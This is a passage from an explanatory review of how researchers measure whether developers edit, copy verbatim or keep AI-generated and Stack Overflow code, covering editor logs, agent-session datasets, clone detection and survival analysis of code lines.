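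The researchers then had to find each completion again in the later files. Their program compared the opening lines of a developer's saved files to identify versions of the same file, and skipped any version saved within ten seconds of the previous one. It used Git's comparison tool to follow the completion's lines from version to version, even when the code around them changed. It then measured how similar each later snippet was to the original completion, using a language-model score called CodeBERTScore. It discarded snippets that scored below 0.68, except those that scored zero, which it kept so that the data would include complete deletions. One of the researchers traced the edits by hand in a sample of 125 pairs, and the program had detected 94.7% of them.

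The dataset follows 5,831 completions for a median of about 50 minutes. By the end of that period, developers had mostly either kept a completion almost whole or removed it. They abandoned 31% of completions within 15 minutes, and the total volume of editing fell steeply after that. The first edit was a removal 21% of the time.

The 31% of completions counted as "abandoned" seem to include some that developers didn't permanently delete. For a later experiment, the researchers excluded completions that ended with no code, which left 4,710. So only 1,121, or 19%, had no code left at the end. Developers may have commented out the rest of the 31%, or deleted them and later restored them.

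Liang and colleagues' conclusion that developers put little effort into editing AI code is too strong. Developers' own additions made up less than 5% of the final code in only 36% of cases. The median edit distance between a completion and its final version was 329 characters, although the median completion was only 97 characters long. The two medians may not describe the same completions, but they suggest that many developers added a good deal of new code to what they had accepted.

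The researchers also had a language model sort the edits into four types:

| Type of edit | Share of saved versions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing functionality | 56% | Adding a method, changing the logic |
| Improving code quality | 14% | Fixing a syntax error, adding a comment |
| Customising | 10% | Renaming a variable, changing a printed text |
| Removing | 9% | Deleting the completion or commenting it out |

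These shares add up to 89%. The model could also label a line "unchanged", which may account for the rest.

The 56% is probably too high for the typical completion. The model was instructed to choose "changing functionality" whenever a line was ambiguous. The shares also count saved versions, not completions, so a completion that someone worked on for days counts far more than one that disappeared in a minute. Changes to functionality tend to come last, after developers have decided to keep the code and fixed its errors, so long histories contain more of them.

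The 56% covers edits that change what the code does. Correcting `<=` to `<` in a faulty loop counts, but so does adding a feature that nobody had thought of when the suggestion appeared, so the figure is not a count of bugs found.

### What the similarity threshold removes

DECODE started with 4,110 developers who had accepted completions and kept 28% of them. Most of the loss came in the cleaning step, which removed malformed data and applied the similarity threshold. Before cleaning, there were about 78,000 pairs from 4,000 developers, and afterwards there were 56,000 pairs from 1,000 developers.

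This filter could exaggerate the two peaks. It may exclude a thoroughly rewritten completion because the new version scores below 0.68, but it keeps a deleted one because of the exception for zero. Suppose developers leave 40 of 100 completions almost whole, rewrite 30 and delete 30. If the filter excludes 20 of the rewritten ones, the rewritten share falls from 30% to 12.5%, while the almost whole share rises from 40% to 50% and the deleted share from 30% to 37.5%.

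A rewritten completion can also stay in the data without its later edits. Liang and colleagues noticed that the threshold removed many edits but few whole histories, and inferred that it cuts off a history once the code differs too much from the original. The last version to pass the threshold is then treated as the final one, so the completion appears less edited than it was.

A dataset with a different matching method has the peaks too, so they are probably not just a product of the filter. The data come from Ansible Lightspeed, an assistant for Ansible, a language IT staff use to set up and manage computers. The user describes a task in a line of English and the tool suggests the code, about six lines on average. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) analysed the suggestions that 3,910 returning users received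 between April 2023 and May 2024. Users left 61% of the accepted suggestions untouched, deleted 18% and edited the other 21%, mostly lightly.

### A stricter acceptance rate

Sahoo and colleagues used these edits to correct the acceptance rate. They consider the usual rate misleading, since it includes code that the user deletes a moment later. Under their "strong acceptance" rule, a suggestion counts only if the user accepts it, doesn't delete it, edits less than half of it and leaves its critical parts alone. In Ansible the critical part is the module name, which determines what action the task performs. Their published counts show how much each condition lowers the rate:

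| Condition added | Suggestions left, out of 62,099 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with Tab | 40,938 | 65.9% |
| Not deleted afterwards | 33,502 | 53.9% |
| Less than half edited | 30,789 | 49.6% |
| Module name unchanged | 30,483 | 49.1% |

Deletions account for 12 of the 17 percentage points. The researchers can't tell why users deleted so much, but they offer two explanations. Users may have found the grey suggestion text hard to review and accepted it to read it properly, in which case they deleted the code after checking it and judging it unsuitable. Or they may have been trying out different descriptions and throwing away the answers, in which case they may hardly have looked at the code.

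The condition about module names shows how hard it is to write a rule that separates rejection from taste. Users changed the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions. In 346 of these, they only shortened it, for instance from `ansible.builtin.debug` to `debug`, which is the same module. Lightspeed writes the long form because Ansible's style guidance recommends it, but these users evidently preferred the short one. The strong acceptance rule counts all 346 edits as rejections. In another 336 cases, users switched to a different module with a similar function. The effect on the overall rate is small, but a researcher who treated every changed module name as a corrected mistake would be wrong in at least a fifth of cases.

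The 49.1% is a better estimate of how often people used Lightspeed's suggestions, but it is not much better as evidence of checking. Four fifths of the suggestions that meet the rule were never edited, and we can't tell from the log which of those anyone had read.

### Edits that have nothing to do with the suggestion

Developers type and delete all day, so some of the changes they make after accepting a suggestion would have happened anyway. Google's logs allow a rough comparison. Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, studied Transform Code, a feature of Google's internal editor. The developer selects some code, describes a change in a few words and then accepts or discards the result. The researchers used four weeks of logs from early 2025, restricted to people who had used the feature at least 24 times. They looked at what developers did next in the same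 part of the code:

| Next action | After accepting | After rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 32.9% | 20.1% |
| Type | 28.7% | 33.5% |
| Make another request | 11.9% | 24.3% |
| Paste | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| Cut | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Liang and colleagues cite this study as finding that developers directly edited the code 62% of the time after accepting a suggestion. That figure is the sum of deleting and typing (61.6%). Including pasting and cutting would raise it to 72.5%.

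Both percentages cover only the accepted changes that developers followed with another action in the same part of the code within ten minutes. Nam and colleagues set this limit because they couldn't otherwise connect an action with the request, so the percentages leave out developers who accepted a change and moved on to another file. Suppose developers accept 1,000 changes and return to the same code within ten minutes in 500 cases. If they delete or type in 308 of those, the published figure would be 61.6%, but they would have edited only 31% of the changes they accepted. The paper doesn't report how many cases the ten-minute rule excluded.

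After a rejection, the developer's next action was deleting or typing in 53.6% of cases, only eight percentage points less than after an acceptance. Because a rejection restores the developer's own code and leaves no AI code to correct, much of the editing after acceptance may also be ordinary work on that piece of code. However, deletion was almost 13 points more common after acceptance, which fits the idea that developers were trimming what the AI had written. The log doesn't record whether they removed one character or the whole change.

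Over a longer period, the link between deletions and AI code becomes weaker still. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared logs from 800 users of JetBrains editors from October 2022 to September 2024. Half of them used JetBrains' AI Assistant every month from April 2024, and half never used it. The monthly number of deletions rose by an average of 102 each month among the AI users and by 7.6 among the others.

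The deletion count includes every backspace, delete key and undo, whether a person or the AI wrote the text. It doesn't measure how much code was removed, because one undo can remove a ten-line suggestion while removing a misspelt word can take eight backspaces. The AI users' typing also increased by 587 characters each month, compared with 75 for non-users, and people who type more make more typing errors. More typing can't fully explain the rise in deletions, though, because AI users' deletions rose by about 17 for every 100 additional characters typed, and non-users' by about 10.

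Sergeyuk and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference. People may have taken up the assistant as they moved into more intensive programming work, and the "non-users" may have used ChatGPT or another company's tool. In a separate survey of 62 developers, 43.5% thought they had edited their code more often since they started using AI, and half had noticed no change.

### How much of an agent's code reaches a commit

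A developer using a coding agent may never explicitly accept a suggestion, so researchers compare what the agent wrote with what the developer committed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for public GitHub projects whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits. The first release, in April 2026, contained almost 6,000 sessions from 205 projects. By September the dataset had more than three times as many sessions, from 707 projects.

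To attribute each line, the researchers replay the session. They start from the file as it was before the agent began and apply the agent's edits one at a time, in order. After each edit they compare the new version with the previous one and label every line as either original or written by the agent. The last step is to see which of the agent's lines are in the commit. Two rates follow:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote

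code survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines present when it finished

If an agent writes 100 lines and then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones, it has written 120 lines, of which 100 remain. If the developer commits 60 of those, the agent's coding efficiency is 60 ÷ 120, or 50%, and its code survival rate is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%. The survival rate doesn't measure how long code lasts in the project after the commit. In the September data, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%.

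Most of the loss in the first release came from lines that were present when the agent finished but absent from the commit. Baumann and colleagues call these human deletions, and they made up 42% of everything the agents wrote. Developers might have moved some of these lines to another file or reworked them, but when the researchers checked 100 by hand, 92 had not reappeared in any form. It is still unclear why developers removed the code. Some of it may have been bad, and some may have been temporary, such as a script the agent wrote to investigate a bug.

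The rates probably make the agents look better than they are. If a developer gives up on a session and commits none of its code, the log never reaches the public project, so the rates leave out the most complete rejections.

### Why one paper has 44% and another 59%

The introduction to the DECODE paper cites SWE-chat for the claim that developers retain 44% of agent-written code. This figure is the coding efficiency in the April version of SWE-chat, 44.3%. According to an appendix to the newer version, the 59.4% is the same measure on the September data. The DECODE paper mixes the two versions, because its related work section describes SWE-chat as having 18,000 sessions, the size of the newer one.

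The appendix doesn't explain why the rate rose. If the later dataset is three times as large, still includes the early sessions at 44.3% and weighs all sessions equally, the new sessions must average about 67% to bring the overall rate to 59.4%. Better models could have raised the rate. The mix of users and tools also changed, which could have had the same effect. Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%, and about 500 projects joined. The rate would also rise if developers checked less, because they would delete less of what the agent wrote.

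Baumann and colleagues raise that last possibility when they discuss "vibe coding", meaning sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines. In the April data, coding efficiency was 59.0% in these sessions (the similarity to the newer overall figure is a coincidence) and 38.2% in sessions where the person and the agent both contributed. They say the agent's code may have been better suited to the task, or users may have scrutinised it less.

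Part of the gap comes from how vibe coding is defined. When a developer replaces 10 of an agent's 100 lines by hand, the agent's share of the commit falls to 90%, and the session no longer counts as vibe coding. Sorting sessions by how little the person wrote groups together those with the fewest manual corrections, so we would expect more of the agent's code to survive in that group.

### Corrections by prompt

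People who work with agents often tell the agent what is wrong instead of editing the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to find such replies, which they call pushback, and divided them into three kinds. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the work, for example by pointing out a data field that the agent overlooked. In a rejection, the user refuses the work or has the agent undo it. In a failure report, the user tells the agent that something is broken.

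In the September data, users of Claude Code pushed back in 45.7% of turns, or 50.2% counting interruptions. The April figures were 39% and 44%. These figures rely on labels from a language model, which the researchers warn against taking at face value, but users evidently object often. In the April data, they did so about as often in vibe coding as in other sessions, so someone who types no code can still be paying close attention to what the agent does.

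Users who push back often explain what is wrong, but they may have checked only the program's behaviour and not read its code. In one of the paper's examples, a user replies with a screenshot of a feature that still doesn't work.

Edit measures can miss a developer's checking when the agent makes the correction. If the agent rewrites its own code after the developer complains, the new lines still count as AI code. If the developer then commits them all, the code survival rate is 100%, the same as if the agent had been right the first time and nobody had checked. Coding efficiency falls because it includes the discarded lines, but it would fall in the same way if the agent had found the mistake without help.

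### What an edit shows, and what its absence shows

A developer may edit accepted code to correct an error, to suit their taste, to fit the code into the surrounding program, or because they have had a new idea, and it is often unclear which from the edit alone. DECODE's examples of customising include a change from `output` to `output_list` in a line that saves data to a file. The change is a matter of taste if both names refer to the same data. But if the program has no variable called `output`, the original line would have crashed, and the edit corrected an error that the developer may have found by running the code.

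A single snapshot can also contain several of these changes. Nam and colleagues studied requests to Transform Code that Google developers had repeated word for word, evidently because the first attempt had failed. To find out what the developers had wanted, they looked at the code 30 minutes after each request. They reviewed 496 cases by hand, and only 107 remained after they removed those in which the later code included changes unrelated to the request. So even when the AI's answer was probably wrong, the code half an hour later was usually a poor record of the correction.

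Tests could separate some of these cases. If a test fails on the accepted code and passes on the edited version, the edit corrected something, whatever the developer intended. DECODE has no tests for its files. In a study with planted errors, like the one with Clover, researchers know in advance which line needs changing, so they can recognise a correction.

Without that kind of knowledge, the share of suggestions that people edit has the same weakness as the share they accept. Suppose two teams each accept all of 1,000 suggestions, of which 600 are right. The careful team edits 90% of the wrong ones to correct them and 10% of the right ones to suit its style. The indifferent team edits 42% of each kind to rename things or add features, and corrects no errors. Both teams edit 420 suggestions, but the careful team leaves 40 wrong ones unedited and the indifferent team leaves 232. If a better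 model then makes 900 of 1,000 suggestions right, the share that the careful team edits falls from 42% to 18%, although its members check as they did before.

Unedited code is even harder to interpret. The developer may have checked it and found it right, decided it was good enough, or never read it. A lack of edits doesn't mean the developer never read the code, since the Copilot users in Mozannar and colleagues' study seldom edited suggestions they had verified before accepting.

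## How much chatbot and forum code is copied without changes?

Developers also copy code from chatbots in the browser and from forums such as Stack Overflow. The editor never suggested this code, so its log doesn't record an acceptance. Researchers can instead look for verbatim copies, which seem like good evidence that a developer used code without checking it. To find them, researchers have to match text on a website to the same text in a project.

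### Recording the clipboard

In 2021, Stack Overflow began recording when visitors copied something from its site, for an April Fools' joke in which it pretended to limit how much people could copy for free. It logged 40.6 million copies in two weeks. One in four people who visited a question copied something within five minutes, and people copied from code blocks more than ten times as often as from the surrounding text (Stack Overflow, 2021).

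The company recorded each post's score and whether the copied passage was code, but not the copied text or what people did with it. A visitor may have pasted the code into a project, searched for it online, or rewritten half of it before saving the file.

An editor can record that code was pasted but not where it came from. *What percentage of code is copied and pasted* (2022) uses data from Code Time, a plug-in that treated any insertion of more than eight characters as a paste and tracked auto-completions separately. By this measure, pasted code made up 13.2% of what 58,996 programmers added in August 2022. Much of it may have come from their own files, because developers often move or reuse code they wrote earlier.

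### Searching projects for the same code

Researchers who have no record of what developers pasted can search finished projects with a clone detector, a program that looks for similar passages of code. Suppose a forum answer contains the line `total = total + price;`. The strictest search finds only exact copies, which may differ in spacing, layout or comments. A looser search also finds renamed copies, such as `sum = sum + cost;`, and near copies, such as `sum = sum + cost * quantity;`. Many programmers would write such a line without help, so a looser search also finds more coincidental matches. Requiring a longer match removes many of these but misses short copies.

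Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, searched public projects for Java code from Stack Overflow. They wrote search patterns by hand for the ten answers developers linked to most often, ran a clone detector on a sample of popular projects, and looked for exact matches of a much larger set of snippets. Stack Overflow's licence requires anyone republishing its code to credit the source, so Baltes and Diehl also counted how many files containing a copy included a link to the answer or its question.

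| Search method | Snippets | Java files searched | Files with a copy | Files with a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | 10 | 13.3 million | 4,198 | 9.6% |
| Clone detector | 222 | 445,000 | 297 | 23.6% |
| Exact match | 29,370 | 1.7 million | 1,369 | 7.6% |

Baltes and Diehl estimate that developers credit at most a quarter of the snippets they copy. In their survey of 122 developers, 40% said they had added a comment with a link the last time they copied or adapted a snippet. Studies that find copied code only through links therefore miss most of it. They may also overrepresent careful developers, since someone who records where code came from may be more likely to check it.

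None of these searches measures what share of forum code developers leave unchanged, because a heavily edited copy no longer matches. The closest evidence is the researchers' test of the clone detector on files that linked to an answer. The detector found 35% of the linked snippets when they required at least 40 identical tokens in a row (tokens are the names, symbols and other basic units of code), and 53% when they required at least 25. In the other files, the developer may have changed the code, used only a line or two, or linked to the answer for its explanation.

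### Which came first?

Finding the same code in an answer and a project doesn't prove that the project's developer copied the answer. The person who wrote the answer may have taken the code from the project, or both may have used another source. In the exact-match search, Baltes and Diehl removed matches if the commit that added the code was older than the post. They also removed files from copies of Android's and Java's own source code, and snippets they found elsewhere.

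The dates can only rule out that a project copied an answer. A developer who committed the code a year after the post appeared may still have got it from a blog. In the clone-detector search, 12% of the answers linked to an outside source with the same code. One snippet, a list of characters that file names can't contain, produced 272 matches, almost half the total. Most of these files used the list for some other purpose, so Baltes and Diehl excluded all 272 matches.

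### Insecure answers in Android apps

For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) collected 4,019 security-related snippets from Stack Overflow posts about Android. They labelled some by hand as secure or insecure, then trained a classifier on those to label the whole set. In total, 1,161 snippets counted as insecure. They then searched for copies of the snippets in 1.3 million apps from Google's app store.

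Apps come in compiled form, so the researchers converted the snippets and the apps into a common format and compared how data moves from one instruction to the next. This comparison still works after a developer renames variables or reorders lines. To count as a match, an app also had to contain all of the snippet's constants and its calls to security functions.

Matching snippets appeared in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure snippet. An app with nine secure snippets and one insecure one is included in the 97.9%, so the share of copied snippets that were insecure could be much lower.

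The method also undercounts insecure snippets that developers copied and then fixed. Many of the flaws are in constants, such as a fixed encryption key or the name of an outdated encryption method. If a developer replaced the unsafe constant, the app no longer matched the insecure version, so it was not counted as an insecure copy.

### ChatGPT answers and the commits that followed

Researchers can't search for a chatbot's answers as they can for forum posts, because most conversations are private. But ChatGPT lets users publish a conversation as a web page, and some developers link to these pages when they submit code. *DevGPT* (2023) collects these conversations and the commits, pull requests and discussions that linked to them. Its questions for further research include how much developers modify ChatGPT's code before using it.

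In *Patterns of Developer Adoption of LLM-Generated Code Refactoring Suggestions*, Schön, Amjad and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They used DevGPT to find 169 commits whose messages linked to a conversation and contained words such as "refactor" or "simplify". These commits changed 440 files. For each file, they compared the committed version with the most similar piece of code in the conversation.

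One of their measures was edit distance, converted to a scale on which 1 means identical. Another counted the short sequences of characters that the two texts had in common. On both measures, the files formed two peaks, one above 0.9 and one between 0.1 and 0.3. Developers seemed to use an answer either almost unchanged or with major changes, much like those who kept or deleted suggestions in an editor. But the lower peak disappeared when the researchers used a different measure:

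token match rate = tokens in the committed file that also appear in the suggestion ÷ all tokens in the committed file

The token match rate ignores any suggested code the developer left out. Only 96 files had a rate below 1, so in the other 344 (78%), every token of the committed version also appeared in the suggestion. The lower peak therefore came mostly from people who used part of a long answer, for instance when ChatGPT put the code for several files into one block. Some of the 344 files could still contain a correction, because the rate can stay at 1 if a developer changes `<=` to `<` and the answer uses `<` somewhere else.

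A high similarity may also reflect code the developer had already written. People who want code refactored often paste it into the prompt, and ChatGPT returns it with some changes. Schön and colleagues' comparison included unchanged lines as well as changed ones. Suppose ChatGPT returns a 100-line file with 10 lines changed. If the developer rejects eight of the changes and commits the rest, 92 of the 100 lines still match ChatGPT's answer.

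The sample also limits the result. One project supplied 407 of the 440 files. In one of the projects, a script sent requests to ChatGPT, extracted the code from its replies, updated the files and committed them. Schön and colleagues say that many of the unmodified adoptions came from this kind of automation. The developer may have read the code afterwards, but running the script normally produced a perfect match.

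The researchers started from commits that linked to a conversation, so every case involved code or ideas the developer had used. A developer who read ChatGPT's answer, found a mistake and closed the tab would not appear in the sample. The study therefore can't show how often people copy what ChatGPT gives them. The conversations also date from 2023, when ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### How much of the answer, or how much of the commit?

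Developers seem to copy much less code verbatim in pull requests. In *PatchTrack*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2025) studied 338 pull requests that linked to a ChatGPT conversation, 285 of which had been merged. ChatGPT had suggested code for 179 of the merged pull requests, and 116 of those (65%) included some of it. In these, developers used a median of 25% of ChatGPT's code. The researchers conclude that developers usually treat the answer as a starting point.

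This seems to contradict the 78% of files in which every token came from the suggestion, but the two studies divide by different things:

share of the answer used = matching code ÷ code in the answer

share of the commit supplied = matching code ÷ code in the commit

In one of Ogenrwot and Businge's examples, a developer on the poktroll project wanted to remove the spaces at the start of each line of a text. ChatGPT wrote a complete 31-line program, and the developer took only 23% of it, the seven-line function that removes the spaces. If the developer committed nothing else, ChatGPT supplied 100% of the commit. So a developer can use a small share of an answer without editing any of the code they take.

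The 25% is also less certain than it looks. Ogenrwot and Businge checked 89 cases by hand, and their table puts 55 of them above 25%, so the median of those cases must also be above 25%. The table also gives a rough measure of near-complete copying. Developers used more than three quarters of the answer in 14 of the 89 cases, and the researchers classed only three as direct implementation.

How much code matches an answer also depends on where the developer shared the conversation. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2024), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love ChatGPT*, compared DevGPT's conversations with the merged code line by line. Code in commits that linked to a conversation often resembled ChatGPT's answer, but most changes connected with pull requests and issues resembled it little or not at all. The commits came mainly from small projects with one to three authors. Przymus and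 colleagues suggest that people in larger projects used ChatGPT more to draft ideas and support discussion than to write code.

They counted a line as inspired by ChatGPT if its similarity to a line in the answer was at least 0.6, where

similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both lines

This threshold is generous. The Python lines `import os` and `import sys` load different libraries, but they have eight matching characters and a combined length of 19, so their similarity is 2 × 8 ÷ 19, or 0.84. If ChatGPT had written the first line, the second could count as a match even if a developer typed it by hand.

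*Do Prompt Patterns Affect Code Quality?* (2025) reports that DevGPT contained duplicates and conversations unrelated to software. Newer collections have much the same selection problem. For example, DevChat, described in *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (2025), also consists of conversations that developers shared on GitHub. The pull requests that Ogenrwot and Businge studied run only to August 2024. Their results describe people copying code from a browser into a project, a step that coding agents have since made unnecessary for many tasks.

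### A public answer and a private one

Thousands of people may have read a forum answer before a developer copies it. They can vote on it, point out a mistake in a comment or correct the code, so a developer who reads the whole page benefits from their checking. Votes seem to influence what people copy, since Stack Overflow posts with higher scores were copied more often on average.

Still, 52% of the copies from answers were of answers that the asker had not marked as accepted. On Stack Overflow, "accepted" means that the asker chose that answer, not that someone put the code into a project. People also copied answers with negative scores. The most copied of these, with 288 copies, appears to be a shorter version of the accepted answer in the same thread, which had 493, so copying an answer with a negative score isn't necessarily careless.

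A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so if the code is wrong, nobody else can warn the developer until a colleague sees it. For example, in a pull request to the ory/elements project that Ogenrwot and Businge describe, one reviewer consulted ChatGPT about a button and proposed responding to the form's "submit" event instead of the mouse click. Another explained that this wouldn't work, because the click comes first. On a forum, someone might already have raised that objection in a comment on the answer.

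On the other hand, a chatbot such as ChatGPT can use the right variable names and file paths from the start if the developer pastes in the surrounding code. A forum snippet often needs these changed, so the developer has to read at least some of it. Przymus and colleagues found that the ChatGPT conversations behind commits had long prompts, with a median of about 700 tokens, compared with roughly 90 to 260 for pull requests and issues. They think developers were pasting in existing code to get something ready to use. Schön and colleagues also saw cases in which a developer supplied whole files and could use the answer as it was.

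Even if developers copied more code verbatim from chatbots than from forums, that wouldn't mean they checked it less, because the chatbot's code may have needed fewer changes. The existing studies can't establish which source developers copy verbatim more often, because the forum studies start with a known snippet and search for it in projects, while the chatbot studies start with developers who chose to share a conversation.

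The difference can also make flawed chatbot code harder to find than flawed forum code. A flawed forum answer can appear unchanged in thousands of projects, so researchers can search for its text. A chatbot may write the same flaw slightly differently for every user, which leaves no fixed text to search for.

### What an unchanged copy says about checking

A developer on al-folio, a website template, asked ChatGPT to extend a plug-in so that it could fetch posts from a list of web addresses. The project merged all 19 lines of code in the answer unchanged. Ogenrwot and Businge, who didn't test the code, judged that it fitted the project's needs perfectly. The developer had discussed details such as the handling of dates with ChatGPT, so they had evidently thought about what the code should do. At the end of the conversation, they wrote that they and ChatGPT would probably "write a lot of code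 together from now on". This is good evidence of trust, but it doesn't show whether the developer had read or run the code.

The best-documented copied flaw is in a piece of Android code called a TrustManager. When an app opens a secure connection, the TrustManager checks the server's certificate to make sure the server is genuine. Fischer and colleagues found that every custom TrustManager in the snippets they labelled by hand contained only empty methods, which switch this check off. An attacker can then pose as the server and read what the app sends.

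Running the app doesn't reveal the problem, as with the flaws that Oh and colleagues planted. Any certificate errors the developer had been getting will disappear, which may look like proof that the new code works. Empty methods contain no data flow to compare, so Fischer and colleagues had to identify them by name. Some developers may have written these methods without help from Stack Overflow.

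Both the al-folio code and an empty TrustManager could get a perfect score on a similarity measure. A lower score wouldn't show who had checked the code either. In the Mudlet project, 18 of the 39 lines that ChatGPT suggested for fixing a crash reached the final version, partly because a reviewer had asked for simpler control flow. In nylas-python, the developer renamed a class after a reviewer commented on it. In the finished code, these changes look the same as changes the developer made before anyone else had looked.

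Flawed forum answers are like planted errors in that researchers know what is wrong with the code. But to estimate f, the chance that a developer accepts wrong code, researchers would also need to know how many people saw the flawed code and didn't use it. Fischer and colleagues counted only the apps that contained it.

Stack Overflow's copy records could fill part of this gap. In a thread with one secure and one insecure answer, researchers could count how many visitors copied each. If some of those visitors agreed to share their projects, researchers could also see how many removed the flaw after copying it.

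## How is the survival of accepted code measured?

The simplest measure of how long merged AI code survives is the share of lines unmodified after a fixed period, such as a year. But a one-year measure leaves out every line less than a year old, and much of the code from coding agents is that recent. Researchers therefore use survival analysis, which can also include lines they have watched for only a few months. It is a set of methods from medicine and insurance for studying how long people live.

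### A survival curve for ten lines

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measures a line's survival from when a project merges the pull request that adds it until the first later commit that changes or deletes it. The data end on 31 December 2025. A line still unmodified on that date is "censored", which means that the researchers know it lasted at least that long but not when, if ever, it will change. Lines are also censored earlier if the researchers can no longer track them, for instance because a project stops being public.

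Suppose ten lines enter a project on day 0. Developers change two of them on day 10, one leaves observation on day 20, two more change on day 30, and five are still unchanged when the data end on day 60. The usual estimate of survival, the Kaplan-Meier curve, multiplies the shares of lines that get through each day on which something changes:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ) over all days i up to t

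Here dᵢ is the number of lines that change on day i, and nᵢ is the number that were unmodified and under observation just before.

| Day | Under observation | Changed | Censored | Share that gets through | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8/8 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5/7 | 0.80 × 5/7 = 0.57 |
| 60 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5/5 | 0.57 |

The method assumes that the lost line would have fared like the seven lines still under observation. Five of those seven survived, so the lost line counts as 5/7 of a surviving line, and the estimated survival rate is (5 + 5/7) ÷ 10, or 0.57. Counting the lost line as changed would give 0.50, and counting it as unchanged until day 60 would give 0.60.

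This assumption can fail. Rahman and colleagues left out two projects because one was no longer public and the other had rewritten its version history. If projects that disappear also tend to replace their code quickly, a study of the remaining projects will overestimate how long code survives.

The median lifetime is the time at which the curve falls to 0.5. The curve for the ten lines stays above 0.5 throughout the 60 days, so they have no median yet. Researchers can still calculate how long a line stays unmodified on average within the 60 days. This average is the area under the curve, 10 × 1 + 20 × 0.80 + 30 × 0.57 ≈ 43 days.

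Measuring only the lines that changed underestimates how long code survives. Among the ten lines, those that changed had a median lifetime of 20 days, although at least half of the ten were still unmodified on day 60. In *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)*, Gurov (2026) reported a median of 95.7 days among deleted lines and interpreted it as an early "stabilize-or-die" phase. Gurov has since added a notice to the paper withdrawing this claim, because the risk of deletion falls steadily with age, with no threshold.

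### Line lifetimes before coding agents

*Software evolution* (Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia, 2021) provides a baseline from before coding agents. The study tracked 290 million lines in 89 open-source projects, each with at least ten years of history and commits in at least 85% of its weeks. The median project had a median line lifetime of about 2.4 years, and the middle half of the projects had medians between 1.5 and 4.3 years. Individual tokens lasted longer, 2.9 years, because changing one name in a line counts as the end of that line but leaves its other tokens unchanged.

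New lines were the most likely to change. Spinellis and colleagues described each project with a Weibull distribution, in which the rate of change at age t is proportional to t^(α−1). The rate is constant if α is 1 and falls with age if α is smaller. The value of α was below 1 in every project, with a median of 0.52. At that median, a line is about half as likely to change on a given day as a line a quarter of its age. Researchers therefore have to compare AI-written code with other code of the same age. Otherwise, six-month-old AI code would seem more likely to change than a project's code as a whole, even if it changed no more often than other six-month-old code.

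The 2.4-year figure also depends on which projects the researchers chose. They picked successful, long-lived ones and note that the result may not apply to projects that people soon abandon. They also didn't filter out third-party code. In HandBrake, a video converter, the median lifetime was under an hour, apparently because its commits are very large and it includes an entire outside framework.

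### Is it still the same line?

To find out when a line changes, researchers have to recognise it in later versions of the file. The crudest method is to check the same line number in each version. If a developer inserts a line at the top of the file, every line below it moves down by one, and this method can wrongly count them all as modified.

Git's `blame` command, which lists the commit that last changed each line in a file, works better. It omits deleted lines, so Rahman and colleagues ran it in reverse, starting from the merge, to find the last commit in which each line still existed. With extra settings, the command also follows lines that developers moved and files they renamed.

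In a later paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab compared three ways of tracking lines. One of them read the histories of 299 lines by hand to establish what had really happened:

| Method | Reported modifications that were real | Real modifications found |
|---|---|---|
| Line number | 35.9% | 84.0% |
| Reverse blame | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Reverse blame that follows moves and renames | 98.7% | 92.8% |

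In a larger sample of lines from human pull requests, tracking by line number counted 64.5% of lines as modified, compared with 29.0% for the method that follows moves and renames. That method misses some changes, often because the same file contains another line with identical text. The 299 lines came from files with fairly short histories, so all three methods may be less accurate in files that are edited more often.

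Even the best of these methods treats an edited line as gone. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, also followed lines through edits. The study covers 32.5 million line births in 120 projects written in TypeScript, a language common in web applications. Whenever a commit deletes a line, Gurov's program searches the lines that the same commit adds for a successor, in this order:

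1. identical text in the same file
2. identical text elsewhere in the project
3. a similar line of the same grammatical type in the same file
4. a similar line of the same grammatical type in another file
5. a nearly identical line of any type in the same file

The program scores how similar two lines are with a weighted sum:

similarity = 0.7 × token overlap + 0.3 × character overlap

Each overlap is twice the number of matching tokens or characters, divided by the total number in both lines. Steps 3 and 4 require a similarity of at least 0.6, and step 5 requires 0.9. Suppose a developer changes `let cnt = 0;` to `let count = 0;`. If every name and symbol is a token, the lines share four of their five tokens, so the token overlap is 2 × 4 ÷ 10, or 0.8. They also share 12 characters, so the character overlap is 2 × 12 ÷ 26, or 0.92. The similarity is 0.84, so the program records the line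 as rewritten instead of deleted.

Without this matching, 8.3 million moved or rewritten lines would count as dead, three for every four lines that really died. The median lifespan of a line would then appear to be 1.3 years, instead of the 3.0 years Gurov finds by following lines through moves and rewrites. The 3.0-year figure is probably somewhat too long, because in Gurov's manual checks the program missed about a quarter of the real deaths and almost never recorded a false one.

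The longer figure better measures how long code stays in a program in some form, but it is less useful for finding out whether developers correct code. If a developer fixes a loop by changing `<=` to `<`, Gurov's program counts the corrected line as the old line surviving. To find corrections, a researcher has to count rewrites as events, but not lines that were only moved.

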